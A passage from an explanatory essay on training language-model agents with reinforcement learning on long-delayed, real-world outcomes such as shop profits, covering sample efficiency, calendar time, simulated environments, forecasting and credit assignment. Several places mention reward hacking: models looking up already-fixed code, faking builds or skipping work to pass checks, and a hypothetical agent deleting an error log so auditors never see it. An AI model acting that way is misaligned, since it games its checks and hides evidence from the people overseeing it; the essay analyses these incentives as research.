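Patel thinks the position is worse than the table suggests, because going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 may take about as much computation as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Without pretraining, most of the computation would go into the stage where the model learns almost nothing from each attempt. The rare successes would also cause large, erratic updates. A common version of the update, which *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) sets out, divides each attempt's difference from the group's average by the standard deviation. One success among 16 attempts then gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds, so the model learns a lot from the lone success even if it was a fluke.

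*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that each token in pretraining provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets at most 1 bit. Ord guesses that agent tasks at the limit of what models could then do took more than a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning offered roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation, and he expects the ratio to fall further as tasks get longer.

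Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers, and much of it is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a plan worked. Patel makes a similar concession and adds that internet text seldom shows a model how to correct the kinds of mistakes it makes. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will limit the breadth of what models learn through reinforcement learning more than the depth, so that they become excellent at the tasks developers choose and improve less at others.

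Some evidence suggests that a few bits of feedback can improve a model a lot. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the tokens in an attempt carries the useful signal, and that this pattern appeared under three training algorithms. If a pretrained model already writes most of a solution well and goes wrong at a handful of choices, it needs to learn only about those choices. This is reason for optimism about tasks the model can nearly do, but a model that has no idea how to run a profitable company has much more to learn.

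The one-bit limit also applies only to pass-or-fail scores. Suppose 16 agents each run a shop and the developer ranks them by profit. A complete ranking can carry up to 44 bits, while 16 pass-or-fail results carry at most 16. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. If luck explains most of the ranking, most of those 44 bits reflect luck.

A more basic objection is that people learn mainly from what happens along the way, not from the final result. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. She learned from what she saw while running the last one, and very little from the single fact that it succeeded or failed. A shop run by an AI would produce sales figures, complaints and supplier prices every day. The calculations above apply only to training that uses nothing but the final score, so they don't limit what a model could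 learn from this daily information.

### Whether more computation makes up for it

Ord later examined results instead of ceilings in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models on AIME, a school mathematics competition. Letting a model write 100 times as much before answering typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the training computation.

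Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training computation because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further scaling required large increases in total computation.

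At first Ord linked this slow improvement to the small amount of information in each attempt, but in an online discussion he accepted a commenter's objection that this theory doesn't fit the data. If each unit of computation delivered a thousand times less information at every scale, a developer would need a thousand times more computation to reach the same result, but each further tenfold increase would bring the same gain as before. The charts show a smaller gain from each tenfold increase, which needs another explanation.

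Ord and the commenter agreed that longer attempts could be part of the explanation. Attempts by DeepSeek's R1 model grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If length keeps rising in step with the number of updates, total computation rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many updates. This would halve the gain from each increase in computation. It also suggests that developers could save computation by stopping attempts from growing, although they have less reason to when they are short of good tasks.

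These data come mostly from one company and one kind of test, and the charts stop at GPT-5, so they are weak grounds for a forecast about later models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, found that average scores, which Ord's projections rely on, didn't extrapolate well to larger amounts of training, while a rating similar to the one used for chess players did. It still describes reinforcement learning as lacking the settled rules for predicting performance that exist for pretraining.

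### Half a million attempts

Suppose a developer makes 500 updates, each using 64 tasks with 16 attempts per task. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real training run. Each update uses 1,024 attempts, so the whole run uses 512,000. If all the attempts for one update run in parallel, and the developer waits for them to finish before starting the next update, the minimum times are as follows.

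| Length of one attempt | Calendar time | Total length of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.7 agent-years |
| 1 day | 1.4 years | 1,400 agent-years |
| 1 week | 9.6 years | 9,800 agent-years |
| 1 month | 42 years | 43,000 agent-years |
| 1 year | 500 years | 512,000 agent-years |

The calendar time comes entirely from the 500 waits, so adding computers doesn't shorten it.

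Computation may not be the main obstacle, even for the longest attempts. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens a day while it runs a shop. That is about 1.8 million tokens in a year, and a little under a trillion over 512,000 year-long attempts. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens of text. The comparison is rough, because the agent also has to reread its records and generating a token costs developers more than reading one. But a large AI company could plausibly afford the computation. Opening 1,024 shops, running them for a year, and repeating this 499 more times would be much harder.

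When the shops cost more to run than the model, it makes sense to spend more on the model. Hilton and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that it is usually inefficient to use a model much cheaper to run than its environment, at least when training from scratch. Larger models tend to learn from fewer attempts, but the gain is limited. The team estimated that in one video game, even an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many interactions as the largest one they trained.

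*Fewer updates.* The developer could make 50 updates with 10,240 attempts each. The total stays at 512,000, but training on year-long attempts now takes 50 years. A single update on all 512,000 attempts would take only one year. Larger groups give more accurate averages, which helps if the results are noisy, as in the digit experiment. But once the average is accurate enough, more attempts add little. A model that gets only one update also makes no further attempts during training, so it can't build on what it learned.

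The developer could overlap the updates by starting a new group of 1,024 year-long attempts every week, without waiting for earlier groups to finish. After the first year, one group finishes each week, so all 500 updates take 10.6 years instead of 500. About 53,000 attempts are then running at once. Starting a group every day cuts the total to 2.4 years, with about 374,000 attempts running at once.

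When a new group starts every day, each result is a year out of date by the time it arrives. The original model makes all the attempts in the first 365 of the 500 groups, because no results arrive until those groups have started. On-policy methods can't use such old attempts very well. They compare how likely the current model and the old model are to take each action, and limit that action's effect on training when the two likelihoods differ too much. Pending results therefore become less useful as the model improves.

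A better starting model can learn from more of its attempts. At a 1% success rate, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain any success, so about 54 of the 64 tasks in each update teach the model nothing. At a 20% success rate, 97% of groups contain both successes and failures. Counting only these mixed groups, the better model learns as much from 76 updates as the weaker one does from 500. This calculation assumes that every mixed group is equally informative and that each success rate stays fixed, though in practice it would rise during training.

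Pretraining could also reduce the amount of practice a model needs. Hilton and colleagues estimated that networks trained from scratch on the video game Dota 2 needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person, and expected a smaller gap for pretrained models. Even without pretraining, their estimate is far below Patel's figure of a million, though the two figures describe very different systems.

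The developer can combine a better starting model with overlapping updates. The last column below assumes a new group every week.

| Length of one attempt | 500 updates in sequence | 76 updates in sequence | 76 updates, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 month | 42 years | 6.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 500 years | 76 years | 2.4 years |

Month-long attempts would work well. The developer would have about 4,500 of them open at once, and the model would be updated only four or five times between the start of each attempt and its result. The 2.4-year figure for year-long attempts is misleading because the original model would have made the attempts in 52 of the 76 groups, so most of the training would consist of learning from what that model did in the first year.

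This is some support for Shah's guess that developers will stop at about a month, although the example's figures could easily be several times too high or too low. The example assumes that longer attempts need no more updates than short ones, which is closer to the theorems for the toy shop than to Chen and colleagues' bound. A company with millions of customers could treat each customer as a separate attempt and get 512,000 attempts at very little extra cost, but it would still have to wait a year to see who renewed.

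## Whether the wait for real results can be avoided

A developer that doesn't want to wait a year to see which customers renew can simulate a year of the business in minutes, train on data from past years, or score something that happens sooner and usually accompanies renewal. These methods all save time, but they differ in how closely the score reflects the real result.

### Copies of the world

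AI companies already do much of their training in imitations of the software people use at work. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. One such environment is a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb with realistic listings. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a program checks the agent's answer. Copies avoid the problem Patel raised, that real sites block agents. Amazon has even sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

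| What the developer pays for | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computation for training on one task, over its lifetime | About $2,400 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such sites to train its ChatGPT Agent. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, so even the $300,000 version of Slack adds only $1,000 per task if it supports 300 tasks.

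The computation figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that each task is used five times, with 64 attempts per use. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, each use costs $480. Mechanize sells environments and wants buyers to pay for better ones, so it has an interest in a high figure. But the prices don't look like much of an obstacle. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

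An environment for month-long work doesn't have to run for a month, because the developer controls its clock. A delivery that would take three weeks in reality can arrive at the agent's next step, so the run lasts only as long as the agent's own work.

Quality is a bigger difficulty than price. A researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that most people have a model write an imitation of a website, and that the result is buggy and useless for training. Models' coding has been improving quickly, so this problem may not last. The scoring also needs many rounds of correction, because models find ways to cheat. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. Several interviewees said the hardest part was managing the people who write the tasks and checking their work.

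Even with better code, the builder wouldn't know how people react. In the Airbnb copy, the right answer is a fact in a database that the builder filled. If the task were to let a flat for profit, the builder would have to decide how many guests book at each price and what neighbouring hosts do when the agent undercuts them. Reed, following Hayek, says this information doesn't exist until somebody makes the offer. The builder could have language models play the guests, but training would then reward whatever persuades those models, and further training would make the agent better at exploiting the ways they differ from real people. Copies therefore reproduce nearly all of the true outcome when it is a fact about software, but much less when it depends on what people choose.

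### Results that are already in

Developers can avoid the wait by using real outcomes that have already happened. For example, a developer can show a model only material published by February, ask for the probability that a parliament would pass a bill by March of that year, and score the answer immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights in this way. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 software-generated questions. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date. They used each question only once, in date order, because a model trained on the same question again can memorize the outcome.

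The reward was based on the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it believes. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
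|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| After 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| After 110,000 questions, combining seven answers | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

The small model ended up forecasting slightly better than o1 but much worse than the betting market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, its forecasts earned $52 and o1's earned $39.

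The training was also unstable. The common update that divides by the standard deviation made the model overconfident, and 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%. Turtel and colleagues think the division shrinks the penalty for rare, large mistakes, which a forecaster most needs to learn from. Dropping the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model began mixing Chinese into its English and writing gibberish, so they added penalties for both.

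There is good evidence that models trained to forecast learn from the real outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) compared models trained on real outcomes with models trained on randomised ones, and found that the real outcomes improved accuracy by 7–10%. A larger successor, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained a model with 32 billion weights on 5,120 questions that took days to several weeks to resolve. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large without this training scored 0.211.

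These models forecast from material that somebody else had collected. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the agent do its own searching, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. The agent was trained on 2,113 old questions that had resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date, so there was no wait for results. Waiting up to 90 days for the slowest question in each of the run's 33 updates could have taken about eight years.

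Afifi and colleagues report that every model they tested scored slightly worse than a forecaster with no information who always answers 50%, which gives a score of 0.250 (lower is better). Their small model scored 0.254, ahead of all the leading models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was already nearly certain, but market prices still scored 0.189. Training made the small model's stated probabilities more realistic, and the model also searched less often.

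One of their published examples also shows that scoring a forecast by its result can miss errors in the reasoning behind it. The question, as of June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. In its notes, the agent treated his return to office as still undecided. It put the probability of a meeting at 20%, and because no meeting took place, the forecast earned an excellent score of 0.04.

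*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait but does not remove it. The system selects about 500 questions a day that should resolve by the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. An agent makes its forecasts at 20:00, and the system stores each attempt. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the answers, scores the stored attempts and updates the model's weights. Three openly available models improved over successive rounds. This setup meets every condition for real-world outcome training except the delay of weeks, and the same storage method would work for questions that take a month to resolve.

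All of this works, as did KellyBench's replay of an old football season, because the outcomes are "independent of the model", in the words of Turtel and colleagues' 2026 paper. We can therefore use one result to score any forecast, but a shop's records only let us score the decisions the shop made. If it charged £10 and sold 200 items, nobody knows how many it would have sold at £12.

The records can also mislead. If the owner cut prices only in slow weeks, low prices will appear alongside poor sales, and a model could wrongly learn that cheap goods put customers off. An analyst who knows why the owner cut prices can correct for this. But if the price always stayed between £9 and £11, no correction will show what happens at £15. When a model learns long sequences of decisions from old records, errors also build up along the chain, as they did in Park's experiments.

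A developer could still use a well-trained forecaster to predict how a new plan would turn out, and use the prediction as the reward. The agent would then be scored on predicted consequences, which is Edelman's middle ground. The forecaster would be least reliable about plans unlike anything people had tried, including the strategies that Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover.

### Early signs of a late result

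Economists and medical researchers have worked on slow outcomes for decades. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes one of their methods, which is to predict the late result from several early ones.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a series of welcome emails will raise annual renewals. In its records of past customers, each extra day of use in the first month goes with a two-percentage-point higher chance of renewing. The company then sends the emails to a random half of its new customers. If that half uses the product on three more days in the first month, on average, than the other half, the company can predict a six-point rise in renewals eleven months early. With many early measurements $s$ and known customer characteristics $x$, the index is the expected long-term result $Y$ given all of them, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$.

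The prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- The company chose who got the emails at random, or can adjust for how it chose.
- The emails affect renewal only through the early measurements. Emails that increase use but also annoy people would break this assumption.
- Early behaviour predicts renewal in the same way for new customers as for old ones. A post on a World Bank blog imagines someone using Mexican employment data to predict the effects of job training in Guatemala.

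The company can't test the second assumption when it needs the prediction, because nobody in the experiment has reached the renewal date.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. With a year and a half of data from Riverside, their estimate came close to the real long-term effect. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects an estimate, was also 35% smaller than with the real nine-year results. Matching that precision with the real results would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. An index ignores luck that comes after the early measurements, which would be very useful to a developer struggling with five-year profits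 that are mostly luck. But this is one programme in one state, and Athey and colleagues say that researchers need to build a library of indices that have worked.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training a policy. It used an index to learn whom to target, then checked the results against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that aimed for higher revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than existing practice. Companies often use something this simple, though. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers industry practice, describes an "autosurrogate", where the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, is used to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

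Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for those it chose. Waiting two months for every result slows learning, but a click on the first day is weak evidence of a lasting habit.

Their method predicts the two-month result and revises the prediction as listening data arrive. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two new shows, and after ten days 300 have returned to the first and 80 to the second. Neither final figure is available yet, but the system can already recommend the first show more often, while allowing for a wide margin of error that narrows each day. McDonald and colleagues found that this did substantially better than either waiting for the full result or using only short-term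 measures. The follow-up, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), describes a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users, after which Spotify adopted the method for its podcast recommendations. Unlike the original design, the tested version did not deliberately try uncertain shows to learn about them.

This is strong evidence that a company can act on two-month results without waiting two months each time. Spotify can do this partly because it has an enormous number of listeners and its new shows resemble old ones. Predicting how a company will do in its fifth year is harder, because there are far fewer past cases to learn from and new companies resemble them less closely.

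Early measures can also move in the opposite direction from the final result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of people who stay. This can happen if an unmeasured factor, such as how much free time a customer has, affects both engagement and retention.

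Reinforcement learning would make such failures more likely. Athey and colleagues checked their index on a programme that people had designed to help participants find work. Training a policy to raise the index would reinforce anything that raises it, which could include pushing people into temporary jobs that end just after the sixth quarter. Early employment would then no longer predict later employment, even though it did in all the earlier data. A developer would have to keep collecting long-term results to notice this, so the index lets it wait less often but doesn't remove the need to wait.

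### Credit for the steps along the way

Another approach is to improve credit assignment, so that training no longer penalizes good steps in a failed attempt. Researchers often study this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on the table.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this problem in a model with 1.5 billion weights. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations were credited in one attempt and blamed in another. In 39–47% of attempts, the agent completed at least one part of the task but failed overall, and received the same reward of zero as an agent that had achieved nothing.

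BEACON uses milestones, the moments when the simulator registers a completed part of the task, such as picking up an egg. Steps leading to a milestone earn credit that shrinks by 5% for each step further back, so a step taken ten steps earlier gets about 60% as much. BEACON compares this credit only among attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds the usual comparison of final results. On long tasks, the agent trained with BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for ordinary outcome-based training and 79.5% for a stronger rival method that compares actions taken in identical situations.

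"Long" in this experiment means that a perfect agent would need more than seven steps. The simulator also supplies the milestones, and a business has nothing equally reliable. Signing a first customer looks like progress, but the customer might never pay.

A critic is a second network that estimates, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt will end, and it doesn't need milestones. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary critics by returning to the same point in a task, trying several next actions, and playing each one out several times to see which led to better results. The further the actions were from the end of the task, the less accurately the critics ranked them, and at the greatest distances the critics did little better than chance.

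Liu and colleagues therefore also train the critic to predict the probability of eventual success. If an action raises that probability from 40% to 55%, it gets a credit of 0.15. The method gives these credits less weight when the critic's recent predictions have been poor. It improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared it with, a useful but modest gain.

In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) train a model without a critic. After an attempt ends, they show the model the ending and measure how much this raises the probability it assigns to each of its own actions. A small model trained this way reached 96.35% on ALFWorld. They caution that the measure reflects an action's relevance to the ending "rather than causal contribution". *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 96.88% with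 a different method, so scores on this benchmark can't rise much further. In both papers, attempts end after at most 50 steps and take place in text simulations with no calendar delay.

Better credit assignment mainly reduces the number of attempts a developer needs. A critic could also save calendar time, because it can score unfinished attempts after learning from finished ones. A developer with a critic trained on earlier companies could start updating the model in the first month of a new company. But the developer would first need enough finished companies to train the critic. Actions in the first month are also the furthest from the final result, and Liu and colleagues found ordinary critics least accurate for such actions.

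### Getting more from each attempt

Patel's entrepreneur learned mostly from what she saw along the way, so another approach is to train on the whole experience as well as its score. Suppose a model runs a shop for three months and keeps notes on suppliers, complaints and sales. With the notes in its context window, it handles a supplier's offer better than without them. The developer can ask the model thousands of questions with the notes in context, then train the same model to give the same answers without them. Training reduces the difference between $\pi(\cdot \mid n, x)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $n$ is the notes and $x$ is a question. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own better-informed answers.

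This method could teach a model far more than a single pass-or-fail bit, because every word of every answer gives the model something to match. Patel's scenario for 2027, in which lessons from one user's session reach everyone, needs a step like this. But the method copies the model's own interpretation of events. If the model attributes a drop in sales to a price rise when roadworks outside caused it, that mistake goes into the weights. The notes from the first three months also can't contain what happens in the fourth year.

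A developer could also use the shop's records to train a network that predicts the next day from the current situation and the agent's action, then let the agent practise on its predictions. MuZero similarly planned its moves in board games with a learned model of the game. But it had millions of games to learn from, and a chess move has the same effect every time.

A learned model of a business has the same gaps as the records it was trained on, and its small errors compound. If it overestimates demand by an extra 0.1% each day, it will be 44% too high after a year. An agent that practises in the model for long enough will also find actions that work only because the model is wrong. Developers can limit these problems by keeping simulated runs short and returning often to the real shop. That could greatly reduce the number of real shops they need, but somebody still has to run the first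 ones long enough to record the late effects.

### What the shortcuts reward

The danger that Cohen describes depends on what training rewards, so a faster score doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a critic's estimate of success is $p_t$ after $t$ steps, and the final result is $z$. The changes in the estimate from that point on add up to

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)+(p_{t+2}-p_{t+1})+\dots+(z-p_{T-1}) = z-p_t.$$

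The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final result minus the critic's earlier prediction. A critic assigns credit sooner and with less noise, but training still pushes towards the final result. For example, an agent might delete an error log in February that auditors would have read in November. If the critic has learned that missing logs tend to precede good annual results, the deletion earns credit in February, so the agent still has an incentive to tamper even though the developer has avoided the wait.

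Scoring each month's sales separately would give the agent no credit for preventing a discovery in November, unless the deletion also affected that month's figure. A surrogate index lies in between. Its designers choose it to predict the long-run result, but an agent can gain only by changing the early measurements, so the agent has more reason to inflate first-month use than to hide evidence until the end of the year. A forecaster trained on past questions can't gain by influencing events, because they are over. A live forecaster could gain this way if people acted on its predictions, because helping an event happen would make a confident forecast correct.

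An early score can weaken the long-run incentive, but it may also greatly reduce performance. When Wang and colleagues removed the final result from BEACON and kept only the milestones, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, because training had reinforced actions that reached a milestone and then led to failure. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where milestones track success more closely, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%. A developer whose agent keeps reaching its monthly targets while the business fails would have a strong commercial reason to put the annual result back into the score.

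## How far the training of reasoning and agent models has gone

Published accounts of language-model training now describe attempts up to a million tokens long, ten to a hundred times the length Lambert gave for maths and code in 2025. But the score still usually comes from a test, an answer key or another model, and it arrives soon after the attempt ends.

### From single answers to whole attempts

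Reasoning models were first trained on problems with a single checkable answer, much as in the eight-attempt update. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 made the approach famous.

Ross Taylor's team at Meta had already tried something very similar with Llama 2. In his talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (AI Engineer, 2026), Taylor describes giving the model more pretraining on maths and science, then rewarding it for answers that a program could check. Its maths scores rose, but it didn't learn to review and correct its working, as o1 and R1 later did. Taylor attributes the difference to better base models, more computation for reinforcement learning, and longer context windows (Llama 2 could hold only about 4,000 tokens). His team never published these experiments, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the finding that reinforcement learning depends heavily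 on what the model learned in pretraining.

Agents that search the web or write software came next. In an Interconnects essay, Lambert said he thought training had made Deep Research better at the separate parts of a long task, without scoring the final result. He suggested the same was probably true of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, an account of a research agent from the same year, describes end-to-end reinforcement learning on single attempts of more than 50 rounds. An agent that kept everything it found could fill its context window within ten rounds, so Moonshot had the model keep important information and discard the rest. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) allowed a search agent up to 120 rounds and 128,000 tokens per attempt. That run needed only 60 updates, compared with 500 in the earlier example. If each attempt took a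 month, 60 sequential updates would still take five years.

*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a much larger Moonshot model, describes "million-token agentic RL". Lambert's reading therefore no longer fits the leading models whose training is public, though he may still be right about Deep Research. But a million tokens is only the bottom of the range he gave for the next stage, which went up to 100 million.

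### Fifty-one million virtual computers

Most of the public record on this training comes from companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the fullest account of K3's training. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. Training and evaluation together used about 51 million sandboxes, started from 1.5 million saved images. Each starting point was therefore copied 34 times on average, which a developer can't do with a real shop.

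At 50 tokens a second, a model would need only about five and a half hours to write a million tokens. An agent could take less time, because much of its context is files and web pages, which it reads far faster than it writes. It could also take longer if the developer pauses the attempt.

The model's computation can take up about 98% of the lifetime of a sandbox, the virtual computer where the model runs commands. In a ten-hour attempt, that leaves about 12 minutes for running commands. In the subscription example, nearly all the time is instead spent waiting for customers.

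Moonshot's engineers take advantage of this by suspending each sandbox when it isn't needed. Saving its state takes 133 milliseconds and restarting it takes 49. They can also copy a finished sandbox and run the scoring program on the copy, so that scoring doesn't alter the original. These techniques make very long attempts much cheaper, but they require an environment that can be stopped and copied. They wouldn't work for a real shop, where customers keep buying, complaining and leaving while the model waits for its next update.

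*GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a model that handles about 200,000 tokens at once and was trained as an agent on more than 10,000 real software tasks, as well as on command-line tasks and multi-step searches. All three kinds of task are verifiable. Even if a search agent reads live web pages during training, its score depends on whether it found the right answer, not on anything that happens in the world afterwards.

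Training on real software tasks also leaves out most of their real-world consequences. SemiAnalysis describes a public project, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's change and all such tests passed after it. A model can earn its reward by making those tests pass. The tests don't show whether the original change lost customers or caused a security breach a year later.

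*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models for different subjects, each trained with its own reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check, and a model scores the rest using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The table compares these disclosures with the four conditions.

| Training | Length of attempts | Source of the score | Actual world? | Judges results? | Weeks or more of delay? | Changes the weights? |
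|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K3* | Up to about 1 million tokens | Mostly checks on work done in a sandbox | No | Yes | No, probably hours | Yes |
| *GLM-5*, agent tasks | Context of about 200,000 tokens | Verifiable software, command-line and search tasks | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Limits differ by reasoning mode | Rules, tests and a model judge | No | Partly | No | Yes |

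Reinforcement learning always changes the weights, and developers now routinely score models by results. They might meet the delay condition next, because an agent that works in a sandbox for three weeks gets its score three weeks after its first actions. This would create the delay without anyone waiting for customers, but the score would still come from a sandbox. Judging by these reports, the actual-world condition is much further off.

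### Judges where no test exists

When a program cannot check the work, the reports on open-weight models describe judging it immediately rather than waiting to see how it turns out.

*DeepSeek-V4* trains the same network to do tasks and to grade attempts at them, which DeepSeek says requires only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned judge. One gives steady scores but is easier to exploit through superficial patterns. The other writes out its evaluation, which makes it harder to fool but less consistent. *GLM-5* also uses examples written by human experts, because models that learn only from model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic.

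A rubric can reward an essay for clear structure and accurate facts, but it can reward a sales plan for increasing sales only if the judge can predict that it will. Lambert expected something like this, writing that the clearer path led from checkable rewards back to human preferences. That path takes developers further from training on real-world outcomes, because the judge's approval replaces the result as the reward. Silver and Sutton's complaint about expert judgement also applies here, and more strongly if the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades.

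K3's environments show why developers also distrust simple outcome scores. According to codepointer, in one set of tasks the model writes programs for graphics chips, and the scoring compares their speed with that of expert versions. It penalises tricks such as storing inputs so that the program can skip work, or reducing numerical precision. Web projects get no reward if they don't build or if the model has faked the result. People wrote these rules with likely tricks in mind. There would be many more possible tricks with a business's accounts, and some might not come to light for years.

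Several developers train specialist models separately and then combine them. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists for different kinds of computer work, with tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. K3 has nine specialists, covering three fields at three levels of effort.

The combining stage is called on-policy distillation. The final model makes its own attempts, and a specialist scores every word. In GLM-5's version, the score for a word is

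$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the specialist and the final model give to the word. If the specialist gives it 50% and the final model gives it 25%, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. A word that the specialist considers less likely gets a negative score. GLM-5 needs only one attempt per task at this stage, compared with 32 in its reasoning training, because it doesn't have to compare attempts with each other.

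A company that trained one specialist model on real monthly sales could then transfer what the specialist learned to its main model without waiting for more sales. It would pay for the slow training only once, though the specialist would be useful only in situations like those it was trained on.

### Rewards from physical experiments

Some companies want to collect rewards from the physical world. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that the start-up Periodic Labs was building a large physical laboratory to train an AI scientist. The AI is meant to test ideas in increasingly realistic simulators, then in real experiments whose results would provide the reward. Google DeepMind was planning an automated materials laboratory for the same year.

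Such training would use real-world results to change the weights, so the only condition it wouldn't meet is a delay of weeks. Experiments in biology can already take days. A few month-long experiments would meet all four conditions, although the agent would be learning what happens in a test tube, which doesn't react to it strategically as customers and rivals do.

According to the same article, a biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, the 512,000 attempts in the earlier example would cost $512 million, about half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on software environments in a year. Enough robots and laboratory space may be harder to find than the money. SemiAnalysis suggests that developers could avoid waiting for the final result by rewarding individual steps or splitting an experiment into separately scored parts.

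OpenAI has also shown GPT-5 proposing changes to a laboratory procedure, receiving the results and trying again without human help. GPT-5 was learning from real experiments in the everyday sense, but this doesn't require changing its weights, so it isn't evidence of training on real-world outcomes.

### Attempts that outlast the model that began them

Lambert named two obstacles to training on very long attempts. One score has to be spread over millions of tokens, and the model has to learn from attempts that an older version of it started. Developers have partial solutions to both.

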